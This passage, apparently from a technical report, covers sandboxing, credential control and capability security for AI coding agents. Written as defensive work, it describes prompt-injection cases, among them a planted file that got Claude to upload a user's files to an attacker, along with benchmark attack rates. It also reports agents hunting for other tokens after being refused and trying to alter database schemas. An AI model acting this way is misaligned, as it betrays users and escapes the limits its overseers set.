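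Suppose Dana's agent wants to run `npm test` in `/home/dana/app`. The recipe would handle it like this:

1. A text filter rejects obvious recursive deletions and fork bombs, which are programs that copy themselves until the machine stalls.
2. A launcher starts a process in a new user namespace and a new network namespace. An ordinary account can't normally create a network namespace, but a process has administrator rights within its own user namespace, and those are enough. The launcher also disconnects the keyboard, so that no program waits for input.
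3. The new process sets a flag that stops it and its children from gaining privileges.
4. It checks which version of Landlock the kernel supports and installs the rules. System folders allow reading, listing and running programs. The project folder also allows writing, creating and removing files.
5. It moves to the project folder and starts Bash with the command.
6. A parent process outside collects the output and kills the whole session if it exceeds a time limit, which was 10 seconds in Su and Wen's experiments.

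The restrictions are in place before Bash starts, so no part of the command runs without them. If P is the command and everything it starts, W the project folder, S the system folders and T the time limit, the sandbox guarantees:

```
writes(P)  ⊆ W
reads(P)   ⊆ W ∪ S
network(P) = ∅
time(P)    ≤ T
```

The command can write only in the project, can read only the project and the system folders, has no network access, and must finish within its time limit. A test run attempts many operations, which the rules would handle as follows.

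| Operation | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Start Node.js from `/usr/bin` | Succeeds | Programs in system folders may run |
| Read the project's source code | Succeeds | It is in the project folder |
| Write a report to `app/coverage` | Succeeds | The project folder is writable |
| Save a temporary file in `/tmp` | Fails | `/tmp` is outside the project |
| Read Dana's SSH key | Fails | Her home directory is on neither list |
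| Delete her photographs | Fails | Same reason |
| Download a missing package | Fails | There is no network |
| Connect over the network to a database on her laptop | Fails | The database is in the host's network namespace |
| Delete the version history in `app/.git` | Succeeds | It is in the project folder |

Some of these failures would only annoy Dana. She could fix the `/tmp` failure by telling programs to keep temporary files inside the project, but tests that need a database would take more work. Read strictly, the published rules even block writes to `/dev/null`, which scripts use to discard unwanted output, so a practical version needs a few exceptions.

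The last row is the most worrying. Su and Wen added the text filter because a destructive command can do harm within the writable folder. The filter would reject `rm -rf .git`, but not test code that deletes the same folder. Dana needs a copy of her history somewhere that sandboxed commands can't write, or a rule that makes `.git` read-only.

### What Claude Code and Codex restrict by default

Codex turns its sandbox on automatically in its default permissions mode, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*. Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user runs `/sandbox` or changes a setting, according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*. When both sandboxes are on, their default limits are fairly similar.

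| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Starts with sandbox on | No | Yes |
| Where commands can write | Working directory, a temporary directory and folders the user adds, except protected paths | Workspace and temporary directories, except `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` |
| What commands can read | Most of the machine, including credential files | On Linux, everything the account can read |
| Network | Only through a proxy, with no domains allowed at first | Off |
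| Native Windows | No sandbox | Windows sandbox |

According to Daniel Vaughan, Codex on Linux uses bubblewrap to make the whole filesystem read-only, then reopens selected folders for writing. It also adds a seccomp filter. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that the protected folders and everything inside them are read-only, so a command can't erase a project's version history in the default mode. For a folder without version control, Codex recommends starting in a read-only mode.

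These choices would change the outcome of Dana's earlier accident, in which an unset variable turned a cleanup command into `rm -rf /*`. Under either default, `rm` could still delete the files in her project, but her photographs, keys and backup drive would survive. Codex would also protect `.git`, so she could restore everything she had committed. Su and Wen's stricter rules would save the project too, because `rm` couldn't list `/home` and so wouldn't reach it.

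Both products leave most files readable because compilers, package managers and other tools keep their settings and libraries all over the disk, so a sandboxed command in Claude Code can read `~/.ssh` and `~/.aws/credentials`. It also inherits any secrets in Claude Code's environment variables. Users can block particular files and variables, but they have to know to do it. In Anthropic's exercise with the pasted prompt, this default would have let a command read the employee's Amazon keys, but the upload would have failed unless someone had approved the destination.

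Claude Code's sandbox applies only to shell commands and the processes they start. The built-in tools for reading and editing files follow permission rules instead, so blocking a file in the sandbox doesn't stop the Read tool from opening it. Hooks and local MCP servers run with the user's full access. When the sandbox blocks a command, Claude can ask to rerun it outside the sandbox, unless the user has chosen a strict mode. Anthropic therefore considers this sandbox insufficient by itself for fully unattended work. It offers a separate program, the sandbox runtime, that puts all of Claude Code, including its file tools and hooks, inside one boundary.

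These sandboxes do not keep the files an agent reads secret from the company that runs the model. If the agent reads a password file, the contents go to that company with the rest of the prompt.

### Egress control

An agent without network access is too limited for a developer who needs to install packages or fetch documentation. Egress control is a compromise that lets a command send data only to approved destinations. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that a sandbox needs both file and network limits. A command with unrestricted network access can send out any file it can read, and a command that can change any file can probably remove the network limit.

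In the usual design, the kernel removes the command's direct route to the internet, and the harness provides one way out, a local connection to a proxy that runs outside the sandbox. When `npm install` needs a package, it sends the proxy a request to connect to the registry, and the proxy checks the host's name against an allowlist. Direct connections fail, so the limit holds even if a program tries to bypass the proxy.

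In Claude Code, the list of allowed domains starts empty, and the permission mode determines what happens when a command requests a host that isn't on the list. In Codex, network access and the proxy are separate settings, and the proxy is off by default. Users who turn on only network access may not realize that commands can then connect anywhere. With both on, Codex allows only the domains on the user's list, gives "deny" rules priority and blocks private addresses, where a company's internal services often are.

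OpenAI (2026) describes stricter rules for its own staff, who can't turn the sandbox off. A central policy allows expected network destinations, blocks some, such as `pastebin.com`, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. In the cloud version of Codex, a setup phase has network access and any secrets it needs to install software. Codex then removes the secrets, and the agent works offline by default.

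### Three patterns at Anthropic

Anthropic uses a different kind of sandbox in each of its main products, depending on where the code runs and how much the user can be expected to understand.

| | claude.ai | Claude Code | Claude Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern | Temporary container on a server | Process sandbox on the user's machine | VM on the user's machine |
| Boundary | gVisor and Anthropic's server infrastructure | Seatbelt or bubblewrap | Hypervisor and a separate Linux kernel |
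| User's files within reach | None on the user's machine | Project for writing, most others for reading | Folders the user has shared |
| User has to judge commands | No | Yes | No |
| Main cost | Container start-up | Very little delay | Starting a full VM |

The claude.ai container lasts for one session and has no access to the user's computer. Claude can therefore do little damage to that computer, but it also can't work on a project stored there. Anthropic's main concern with this product is protecting its own servers and keeping customers isolated from one another.

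Claude Code works directly on the user's files. When Anthropic added the local sandbox, permission prompts fell by 84%, because most commands could run inside the boundary without approval. The gain in safety comes from limiting what those commands can do. The drop in prompts doesn't show that people make better decisions about the ones that remain.

A weakness of this pattern is that the process that decides whether each command runs inside the sandbox is itself outside it and can make exceptions. A tired user, or an agent acting on a planted instruction, may get that process to run a command without the sandbox.

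Cowork is for office workers, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that requires no decisions from them. The VM can access only the folders the user shares and Cowork's own settings folder. Passwords and keys stay in the host's keychain. The user can share a folder as read-only, with full write access, or with write access but no deletion. The last option would stop an agent from deleting a contract but presumably not from overwriting it. Overwriting was the most common harm in the reports Zhong and colleagues studied.

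At first, Anthropic ran the whole agent inside the VM, so no outside process could grant an exception. But if the VM failed to start, Cowork stopped working. The company then moved the agent loop out and left code execution inside, so Claude can still respond and help fix the problem if the VM fails. It judged the loss of security to be minimal, because the VM still restricts the code. It also moved local MCP servers out, partly because some need to connect to programs on the host, and lets administrators decide which ones to allow.

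### Keeping the agent outside the sandbox

A set of tools that the software company Prime Radiant released in November 2026 uses a similar split. Willison (2026) explains in *External sandboxes for coding agents* that the agent runs on the user's Mac as usual but sends its commands to a separate Linux VM. The VM can access only the folders the user shares, each either read-only or writable, and has no network access until the user allows particular hosts. A proxy can also add secret keys to approved requests on their way out, so the keys never enter the VM.

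Willison chose this arrangement over running the agent inside the sandbox because an agent there can modify itself or its surroundings, which makes the boundary harder to audit. In the demonstration with the coding agent Pi, the user turns off Pi's built-in tools so that file reading and editing also go through the VM, whereas Claude Code's sandbox does not cover its file tools. The harness still runs on the host with the user's full authority, so the user has to trust its code and anything else it can start there.

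Prime Radiant released three prototype sandboxes that accept the same requests. One emulates a PC inside Node.js, one uses Apple's container software, and the third uses the emulator QEMU. A user can change the sandbox without changing the agent, or switch to a cheaper model and keep the same limits. Willison thinks keeping those limits is important because smaller models make more mistakes and are easier to trick. A VM restricts any model's commands equally, while automatic reviewers such as auto mode belong to particular products.

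### Comparing products

Developers can also choose from a growing number of separate sandbox products. Amiet (2026), in *Sandboxing AI Coding Agents*, a comparison from the security company Kudelski, covers nono, Docker Sandboxes, Microsandbox and OpenShell. These four divide along the line between a shared kernel and a separate one:

- nono applies Landlock on Linux and Seatbelt on a Mac, according to Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*.
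- OpenShell, from NVIDIA, combines Landlock with seccomp and blocks every outbound connection that its policy doesn't list.
- Docker Sandboxes runs each agent in a microVM.
- Microsandbox also uses microVMs, with a separate kernel for each sandbox.

A separate kernel better protects the host's kernel from attacks, but it doesn't by itself control where data goes. *Why your AI agent needs two sandboxes* (Geiger, 2026), written for Red Hat, therefore recommends using two products together. OpenShell can catch an attempt to send out data but can't stop a kernel exploit, while Red Hat's VM-isolated containers confine the exploit but don't filter network traffic. Red Hat sells one of the two, but the reasoning also applies to other products, so buyers should check the kernel boundary and the egress control separately.

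Prasakis is more cautious about ranking the mechanisms. He accepts that a microVM isolates better than a container, but considers the comparison with Seatbelt open, because Seatbelt enforces a detailed policy and the answer depends on which attacks the user expects. In September 2026, TNG Technology Consulting's *AI Insight #5* reported a test of four sandboxes (nono, Claude Code's and two of TNG's own) against six kinds of attack. None blocked everything, but each was better than no sandbox.

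Many people still run coding agents without a sandbox. Prasakis surveyed 68 users of these agents and found that fewer than 40% used one. He recruited them through his own contacts, a start-up community in Zurich and Georgia Tech, and treats the result as an informal signal. Obstacles included sharing files with the sandbox and setting up a working environment inside it. He then built SideKernel, a microVM sandbox for Macs, and compared it with similar products on 23 features related to these obstacles. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes scored highest, though Prasakis chose the tests and ran them himself. Partly because of these obstacles, a built-in sandbox that starts automatically, as in Codex, may protect more people than a stronger one they have to install.

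### Designing for what crosses the boundary

A useful sandbox has to let some things through, such as finished files, network requests and the agent's messages. Anthropic's experience suggests that securing these exchanges deserves at least as much attention as isolating the agent. Across its products, hypervisors, gVisor and seccomp proved dependable, and the failures came from newer parts the company had built around them.

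Anthropic found that data could leave Cowork through a domain on its network allowlist because the proxy checked only the destination. Anthropic now treats allowing a domain as allowing every function available there, since a domain that offers downloads may also accept uploads, messages or new accounts. If an agent only needs to install packages, a read-only copy of the registry is safer than access to the public site. If a service has to stay fully available, the proxy can check which account a request uses as well as its destination.

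Files an agent writes can also have effects outside the sandbox, even long after the session ends. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* that programs outside a sandbox may trust what an agent wrote inside it. Developers can reduce this risk by making settings files read-only and by treating an agent's output as untrusted code, which they review or run in another sandbox first. Anthropic advises that after an unattended run, users check the folders they left writable.

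Strong isolation can also hinder a company's security team. Security software on a laptop normally monitors the programs running there, but Cowork's VM appears to it as a single process whose contents it can't inspect. Anthropic lets administrators collect activity logs afterwards, but acknowledges that these don't replace live monitoring. A company should decide how it will monitor the VM before giving one to every employee.

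Of the ways an agent can affect things outside a sandbox, credentials are the hardest to control with the sandbox alone. Suppose Dana allows connections to GitHub and leaves her access token inside the sandbox. The agent can't access her photographs, but it can change any repository the token allows her to change.

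## Least privilege for accounts and credentials

A sandbox on Dana's laptop can't limit what an agent does with her GitHub token, because those actions run on GitHub's servers. When the agent deletes a remote branch, `git` sends GitHub an encrypted request that includes the token. To the laptop's kernel, this is just data going to a permitted host. GitHub looks up the token's account and deletes the branch if that account has the right to. A proxy that checks only host names lets the request through, and blocking GitHub entirely would stop the agent from sharing its work. The limit has to come from the credential (the password, key or token that a service accepts as proof of identity) and the rights attached to it.

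### Where a shell finds credentials

Commands rarely contain passwords. For example, `gh pr merge 12` merges a proposed change into shared code using a login that GitHub's command-line program saved earlier. Commands get their credentials from four main places.

| Place | Example | What a command can do |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variable | `GITHUB_TOKEN` | Read it, because programs inherit the shell's variables |
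| Configuration file | `~/.aws/credentials`, or a project's `.env` file | Read it, if the account can |
| Key agent | `ssh-agent` | Log in with the key, but not copy it |
| Logged-in program | `gh` | Act through the saved login, and sometimes print the token |

A key agent is a small program that holds a user's private keys in memory and signs login requests for other programs. It protects the keys from theft, but a command that can contact the key agent can still log in to the user's servers as that user.

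Credentials also tend to end up in many places. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a security design for AI agents in healthcare, reports an audit that found credentials in shell start-up files, in configuration files that every account on the machine could read, and in `.env` files in the agents' workspaces.

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) separates files that are secret because of where they are, such as remote-login keys, from files that look secret because of their names, such as `.env`. A harness can hide the first kind from the agent in every mode. Hiding the second kind can break the project's own tests, because they are also ordinary project files. Leaving them readable avoids this problem but lets an agent that follows a planted instruction read them.

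OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, gives each command only the secrets it mentions by name. According to *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025), its Bash tool scans the command for the names of stored secrets, sets the matching ones as environment variables, and masks their values in the output. This keeps secrets out of the prompt in ordinary use. But the command still receives the real values, so it could send them over the network or print them in an encoded form that the tool doesn't mask.

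### The credential as the point of control

Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, argue that limits on credentials matter more than limits on commands. They found that agents with a terminal did about as well on three business platforms as agents using a web browser. On one platform, ServiceNow, 97.3% of the tool calls made by an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 were `curl` commands, which it used to send requests to the platform.

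They conclude that an allowlist of commands does little to limit what an agent can do with a credential. If `curl` is on the list, the agent can send any request the service accepts, including one that deletes records. Removing `curl` doesn't prevent this, because the agent can write a short script that sends the same request. They therefore regard "the credential, rather than the command line, as the meaningful control point". An account that can only read records can't delete them, whichever program sends the request.

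One of the paper's own results supports this. Its tests included agents that had no shell, only a fixed set of tools for ServiceNow. On 12 tasks, such an agent needed data that none of its tools could fetch, so it used the tools to create a script on the platform and ran it on ServiceNow's server. It could do this despite its narrow tools because the account behind them had the right to create scripts.

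The argument works less well for files on the user's own machine. Dana's log cleanup needed no password or token, so revoking all her credentials would not have saved any of the logs. Most of the harm in the reports Zhong and colleagues collected was overwriting and deletion, which usually need only an account with write access. Bechard and colleagues could set this problem aside because their agents had a separate filesystem without the user's data. They recommend an unprivileged container as well as narrow credentials. Their 97.3% also comes from tasks that all involved a remote service, while a coding agent spends much more of its time on local files.

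On a laptop, the user account limits what an agent can access, as a credential does on a remote service. If the agent ran under its own local account, the kernel would block it from deleting Dana's photographs. She would have to share the project folder with that account, which takes some setup, but it would keep the agent out of her other files without a virtual machine.

### Separate accounts and short-lived tokens

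Giving an agent its own account on each service also makes its actions easier to trace. If an agent deletes a branch using Dana's token, the service's log attributes the deletion to Dana. With a separate account, her employer can tell the two apart and can block the agent without locking her out. Microsoft (2026) warns that an agent without a managed identity and role-based access limits may read or change sensitive data in ways no one intended. Anthropic considers whether an agent should have its own identity or act as an extension of the user an open question, and suggests the answer may be a mixture.

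An agent's account or token needs narrow rights. A token for a code-review agent might let it read one repository and post comments but not merge changes. A read-only token prevents the agent from deleting or overwriting data, but confidential data can still leak. Anthropic still considers an agent with read-only database access suitable for far wider use than one that can write to a live system.

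Expiry limits how long a stolen or forgotten credential remains useful. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends temporary credentials that expire automatically, with higher privileges granted only when needed. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) goes further and proposes that a separate service issue a new short-lived credential for each operation. A token that appears in a log would then probably have expired by the time anyone found it. Expiry offers little protection against the agent itself, which can delete a database within a second of receiving a 15-minute token.

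Claude Cowork combines several of these measures. Its virtual machine receives a single-session token with fewer rights than the user's own login. Anthropic can revoke the token without affecting that login.

Even if every action is checked correctly, an agent can keep rights longer than it needs them. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorizing each call from maintaining least privilege for as long as a grant lasts. An agent may need to edit a file on Monday and make only proper edits, but still have permission to edit it on Friday, when it reads a malicious email.

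### Keeping the secret outside the sandbox

A credential proxy lets an agent use a credential without holding it. The proxy runs outside the agent's environment and adds the credential to requests on their way to the service. Anthropic recommends this arrangement for deployments that need high security.

*Tracekit Box* (2026) describes one version in detail. Suppose Dana stores her GitHub token on the host and binds it to `api.github.com`. Inside the virtual machine, the agent finds only a placeholder, `tkbox_GH_` followed by 32 random-looking characters. When the agent sends a request to the right host with the placeholder in the right header, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token. If the placeholder appears anywhere else in traffic the proxy can read, the proxy blocks the request and records the attempt. The proxy also removes the real token from replies, in case the service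 repeats it.

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) reports a test of a similar design, which keeps secrets in a vault. The process had 20 environment variables, none of which contained a recognisable secret, and none of 12 common credential files existed. A request to GitHub succeeded under the right account, although the process had supplied no credential. All 16 checks gave the expected result.

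These checks show that the process couldn't find the secret, but not that it couldn't misuse the connection. An agent that follows a planted instruction can still send the proxy a request to delete a repository, and the proxy will attach a valid token. *Caging the Agents* makes the same point about its own proxy, which therefore also limits the rate, destination and size of requests. The token still needs narrow permissions even if the agent never holds it.

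A proxy that protects the user's key may also have to reject other people's keys. An outside researcher disclosed the Cowork leak through an approved domain, in which a malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's key for Anthropic's service. Claude followed the instructions and used that key to upload the user's files to the attacker's account. The attack used none of the user's credentials. Anthropic changed the proxy so that it passes only requests carrying the session token issued to the virtual machine.

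### A database repair with two roles

Suppose Dana works for a company whose online shop won't let customers in Norway check out, and she asks an agent to find out why. The agent logs in to the shop's PostgreSQL database under a role called `agent_read`, which can read the shipping prices and the error log but can't change anything or read customers' addresses.

| Step | Role | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
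| 1 | `agent_read` | Look up the shipping price for Norway | The price is missing |
| 2 | `agent_read` | Try to set the price to 149 kroner | The database refuses permission |
| 3 | None | Ask Dana for 15 minutes' access to change shipping prices | Dana checks the diagnosis and approves |
| 4 | `agent_fix` | Set the price for Norway | The database changes one row |
| 5 | `agent_fix` | Try another change after 15 minutes | The database refuses permission |

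After Dana approves, a separate service that the agent can't control creates the second role:

```
CREATE ROLE agent_fix LOGIN PASSWORD '...'
  VALID UNTIL '2026-12-05 14:15';
GRANT SELECT, UPDATE (price) ON shipping_rates TO agent_fix;
```

The first command creates a login with an expiry time, and the second lets it read the `shipping_rates` table and change only the `price` column. In PostgreSQL, the expiry time applies only to the password. It prevents new logins but doesn't end a session that is already open, so at 14:15 the service must also run:

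```
REVOKE ALL ON shipping_rates FROM agent_fix;
```

With these roles, the database would block an attempt to restructure its tables, like the one in Anthropic's log of agent misbehaviour. But the agent could still change the `price` column, and if it left out the condition that selects Norway, it would set every country's price to 149. Dana could restrict the role to one row, or approve the exact command and have the service run it, so the agent would never have write access.

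The arrangement also depends on the agent having no access to a stronger credential. If Dana's database password is in a readable file in her home directory, an agent that is refused in step 2 may search for it, as one in Anthropic's log did for other tokens, and log in as her.

### Progent's rules for each task

An administrator can define a few roles in advance, as in the database example, but can't write a separate policy setting the rights for every request. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the policy and fixed rules to enforce it.

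A Progent policy lists the tools an agent may call and the arguments it may use. For example, a rule might allow Slack messages only to `alice`. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows, and a rule that forbids a call overrides one that allows it. The model writes the first policy from the user's request, before the agent has read anything an attacker could have written.

The policy often has to change as the agent learns more. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to do the tasks in an email from Alice. At first, the policy lets the agent search only for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to Slack, so the model proposes adding tools to read email and post messages. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model limits posting to that name. One of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the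 inbox to a stranger, which would require permission to send email.

Progent uses a logic solver to compare each proposed policy with the current one. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, and P′ is the proposed replacement, then:

```
narrowing:  A(P′) ⊆ A(P)
expansion:  A(P′) ⊈ A(P)
```

Progent automatically applies changes that narrow an agent's permissions, because they allow no new calls. A change that allows at least one new call is an expansion and needs approval. Even if a planted instruction leads the model to propose permission to send email, the solver will classify the change as an expansion.

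The researchers tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, Slack and office tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the material an agent reads. With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, the share of successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many of its assigned tasks as before. On a second benchmark, ASB, the share of successful attacks fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

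Progent approved every expansion automatically in these tests, to imitate a careless user. The low attack rates therefore show that the model usually wrote sensible policies, but provide little evidence about the value of the approval step. A policy written once and never updated reduced the rate of successful attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that planted instructions may lead Progent to relax its own limits. This remains possible whenever nobody reviews the expansions.

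Only 6% of the policy updates on AgentDojo were expansions, so a reviewer would have had little to do. But that share was probably lower because the researchers had allowed harmless read-only tools from the start.

The results may not carry over to a shell. AgentDojo's tools have separate arguments, such as a recipient and a message, that a rule can check. A shell tool has one argument containing the whole command, so a Progent rule for it would have to check the command text and would share the weaknesses of other such checks.

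### MiniScope's search for the smallest permission

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) calculates permissions without asking a model to choose them. It starts from OAuth, a standard that lets a program use someone's account on a service without learning the password. The service issues a token with one or more scopes, each of which permits a set of operations, called methods. MiniScope uses the service's documentation to determine which methods each scope permits, and treats one scope as broader than another if it permits all the other's methods and more.

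The agent submits a plan listing the methods it intends to call. MiniScope then looks for the cheapest set of scopes that permits the whole plan, where the cost of a scope is the number of methods it permits:

```
minimise  Σ cost(v) · x(v)
```

Here x(v) is 1 if MiniScope grants scope v and 0 otherwise, and every planned call needs at least one granted scope that permits it. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately doesn't always give the smallest total. Suppose a plan needs two calls. Scope A permits the first call and one other method, scope B permits the second call and one other, and scope C permits both calls and one other. The narrowest choices are A and B, whose method counts add up to 4, but C alone covers both calls and permits only 3 methods. Such overlaps are common. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 methods can be called under more than one scope.

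MiniScope prompts the user to approve any scope the agent doesn't already have. The user can grant it once, for the session, or permanently. MiniScope then checks each call and adds the real credential itself, so it also works as a credential proxy. If an email contains an instruction to delete a message after replying, the agent's new plan needs a broader scope, so the user gets an unexpected prompt about deletion.

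Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom, with requests written by a language model. They also asked five models to choose the scopes. Three commercial models matched MiniScope's answer 70–83% of the time, and two open models matched it 20–34% of the time. This comparison shows that models often grant more than a plan needs, but not whether MiniScope's choices are good, because its answers counted as correct by definition. MiniScope added 1–6% to the time a request took. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, 18–60% of requests needed the user's confirmation, depending on how cautious the simulated user was.

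Zhu and colleagues compared the permissions that ChatGPT and Claude requested for connected services with what their tools needed, and found six cases of excessive permissions. ChatGPT's Gmail connection, for example, advertised only the ability to read emails but requested permission to change and delete them. Its scopes permitted 50 methods when 32 would have been enough.

The smallest permission by this count isn't always the safest. If the extra method in scope C deletes a calendar, while those in A and B only read one, then A and B are the better choice despite their higher count. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that MiniScope's developers do not discuss whether there is only one best answer. For some tasks, two sets of permissions may both be as small as possible without either containing the other. One might allow reading a whole mailbox and the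 other editing a single folder, so somebody has to judge which matters more. Zhu and colleagues allow for this by letting developers replace the counting formula.

Scopes are also too coarse for some tasks. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues note in *PAuth* that OAuth can grant a right to make transfers but not one limited to transferring $100 to Bob. An agent given permission to send email so that it can send one message can therefore send a different message to someone else, and MiniScope won't prevent it.

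### When the agent's needs are unknown

It is often unclear at the start what access an agent will need. Dana's agent found that the price table needed changing only after reading it. Granting every right an agent might need would defeat the purpose of least privilege, but an agent with too few rights stops or keeps asking for more. The Model Context Protocol recommends starting with minimal scopes and requesting more as needed. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) adds that more consequential increases should be harder to obtain. It also cites a test of 544 scenarios in which six of 11 agents chose a tool with more privileges than necessary more than 30% of the time, which is a good reason not to leave the choice to the agent.

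Rights that are too narrow cause problems that security tests can miss. A refused request may delay an urgent repair, and a stream of small requests brings back approval fatigue. A frustrated user may give the agent an administrator's password, which allows more access than a moderately generous role would have. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore argues that researchers should measure wrongly refused requests, delays and the burden on users, as well as the attacks a system stops.

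A company can reduce the drawbacks of restricting access by giving agents broad rights to read data that isn't confidential and to make changes it can easily reverse, while granting rights to delete, publish or pay separately and only for a short time. Logs of past work can show which rights a recurring job uses, so the company can remove the others. Short logs can miss rights that the job legitimately but rarely needs, so the agent still needs a quick way to request them.

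A request for more access can come from an attacker. Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, tested a system that hides risky tools until trusted evidence, such as the user's confirmation, shows that the agent may use them. The system blocked the planted instructions aimed at hidden tools, but this protection failed when the planted text could forge the evidence. The service that creates `agent_fix` should therefore get approval directly from Dana, not from a message the agent passes on.

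Access can be misused even when it was properly approved. Until `agent_fix` expires, any command that can use its login has its permissions. If the agent opens a customer's complaint during those 15 minutes and follows a planted instruction to set every shipping price to zero, the database will accept the change.

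## Capability-based security, from operating systems to agents

The database and the kernel both check what an account may do but not who chose the target, so the database accepts the planted price change and the kernel accepts a planted command to read Dana's keys. Under capability-based security, a program gets no rights from its account. It can use a file or service only through a capability, an unforgeable reference that names the resource and grants specific rights to it.

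### The compiler that overwrote the bills

Hardy named the problem in *The Confused Deputy* in 1988, using a story from about eleven years earlier with only minor details changed. Users at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, ran a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. They could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded which language features people used, in a file called `(SYSX)STAT`. To let it write there, Hardy's team gave the compiler a licence to write any file in its home directory, SYSX.

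The company's billing records were in the same directory, in `(SYSX)BILL`. A user learned this name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. Because the compiler had a licence to write in SYSX, the operating system opened the file, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Checking the user's permissions instead would have protected the bills, but it would also have stopped the compiler from recording its statistics, because users had no right to write to the statistics file. The compiler needed both its own authority and the user's in the same run, and it had no way to tell the operating system which one it meant to use for each file.

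Checking file names didn't solve the problem either. The compiler couldn't refuse to write to every file in SYSX, because some users might have good reason to write there, and a rule against `(SYSX)BILL` would have missed the next sensitive file added there. Hardy's team then created a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. When Hardy last wrote down the rules for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

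With capabilities, the compiler would write its statistics through a reference it already held to the statistics file, and the debugging output through a reference the user gave it. A user who had no reference to the billing file could not give the compiler one, and the text `(SYSX)BILL` would not open the file.

An agent that reads a planted instruction is in the same position as the compiler. The attacker supplies a file name, Dana supplies the authority to open the file, and the kernel receives a single request that already combines the two.

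### Access lists and capability lists

The idea is older than Hardy's story. Dennis and Van Horn, in *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (1966), proposed that every computation should run with its own list of capabilities, or C-list. Each entry points to an object, such as a block of stored data, and records what the computation may do with it, such as read, write or execute it. The computation refers to an object by its position in the list, so it has no way to refer to an object that isn't on the list.

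One of Dennis and Van Horn's aims was to let people test faulty programs safely. A debugger could start the program under test with an empty capability list, then use `grant` to copy in selected capabilities, with no more rights than the debugger itself had. For example, it could let the program run a piece of code but not read it. *Early Capability Architectures*, a later account of the design, lists a matching operation, `ungrant`, that deletes a capability from the other program's list.

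Most operating systems instead attached an access list to each resource, recording which accounts may use it and how. Unix's permission bits are a short form of such a list. The two designs differ in four main ways.

| | Access list | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Naming | A program gives a file's name, and the system separately looks up the account's rights | The reference names the file and carries the rights |
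| Delegation | Someone with power over the file edits its list | A program passes on a reference that it holds |
| Narrowing | Every program under an account gets that account's rights | Each program gets its own references, which can carry fewer rights than the giver's |
| Revocation | Someone removes the account from the list | The giver switches off a go-between that it set up in advance |

An access list makes it easy to find out who can open a particular file, but with an agent it is usually more urgent to know everything the program can reach, which a capability list makes easy to find out.

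### Three objections and the replies

Capabilities acquired a reputation for weaknesses that their supporters dispute. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, answered three common objections.

Miller and colleagues argued that access lists and capabilities differ in how rights change. The two designs can seem equivalent because, in a table of permitted actions with a row for each user and a column for each file, an access list is a column and a C-list is a row. But the table shows rights only at one moment. An access list has to name everyone it admits, so administrators fill it with names that rarely change, such as user accounts. A capability system can treat each running program separately, because nobody has to add a new program to any list. That difference matters to Dana, whose agent and text editor run under one account.

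Critics also argued that capabilities can't be confined, since anyone who holds one can give it away. But in most real capability systems, a program can send a capability only to a program it already has a capability to reach. If Dana's agent has no reference to a stranger's program, it can't pass her files to that program. In a well-known argument from 1984, one program stores a capability as ordinary data and another picks it up. This fails if the system keeps capabilities and data apart, as nearly all capability systems do, but it can work where a capability is only a string of characters, because any program that can send text can then send the capability. Agents' credentials are usually strings, so agent designers need another way to keep them from being passed on.

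The third objection is that a capability can't be taken back once it has been given. Miller and colleagues accepted that the holder keeps the reference, but showed how to make it useless. Suppose Dana wants to lend an agent a folder. She gives it a reference to a forwarder, a small program that passes requests on to the folder, and keeps a second reference that lets her turn the forwarder off. When she does, the agent loses access to the folder, and so do any programs it shared its reference with.

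In a 2015 mailing-list reply also headed *Capability Myths Demolished*, Frantz quotes a critic who felt that the paper "cheats a bit" by answering complaints about capabilities with extensions to them. The criticism is fair for systems without forwarders, because Dana can't revoke access to a folder if she handed over a direct reference to it. But forwarders weren't invented for the paper, since Redell had described them in 1974.

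Capabilities let a program keep its authorities separate, but the program still has to use each one for the right purpose. Miller and colleagues also acknowledged this limit, comparing a program that holds several capabilities to a person with a ring of keys. A person who tries every key until a door opens may use one they were given for another purpose. An agent that meets an authentication error and searches for other tokens does much the same thing.

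### Capsicum and the file descriptor

Unix already had something close to a capability. When a process opens a file, the kernel gives it a file descriptor, a number that the process uses for later reads and writes. A process can't forge a descriptor, but it can pass one to another process. But an ordinary process isn't limited to the descriptors it holds, because it can open more files by name with its account's full authority.

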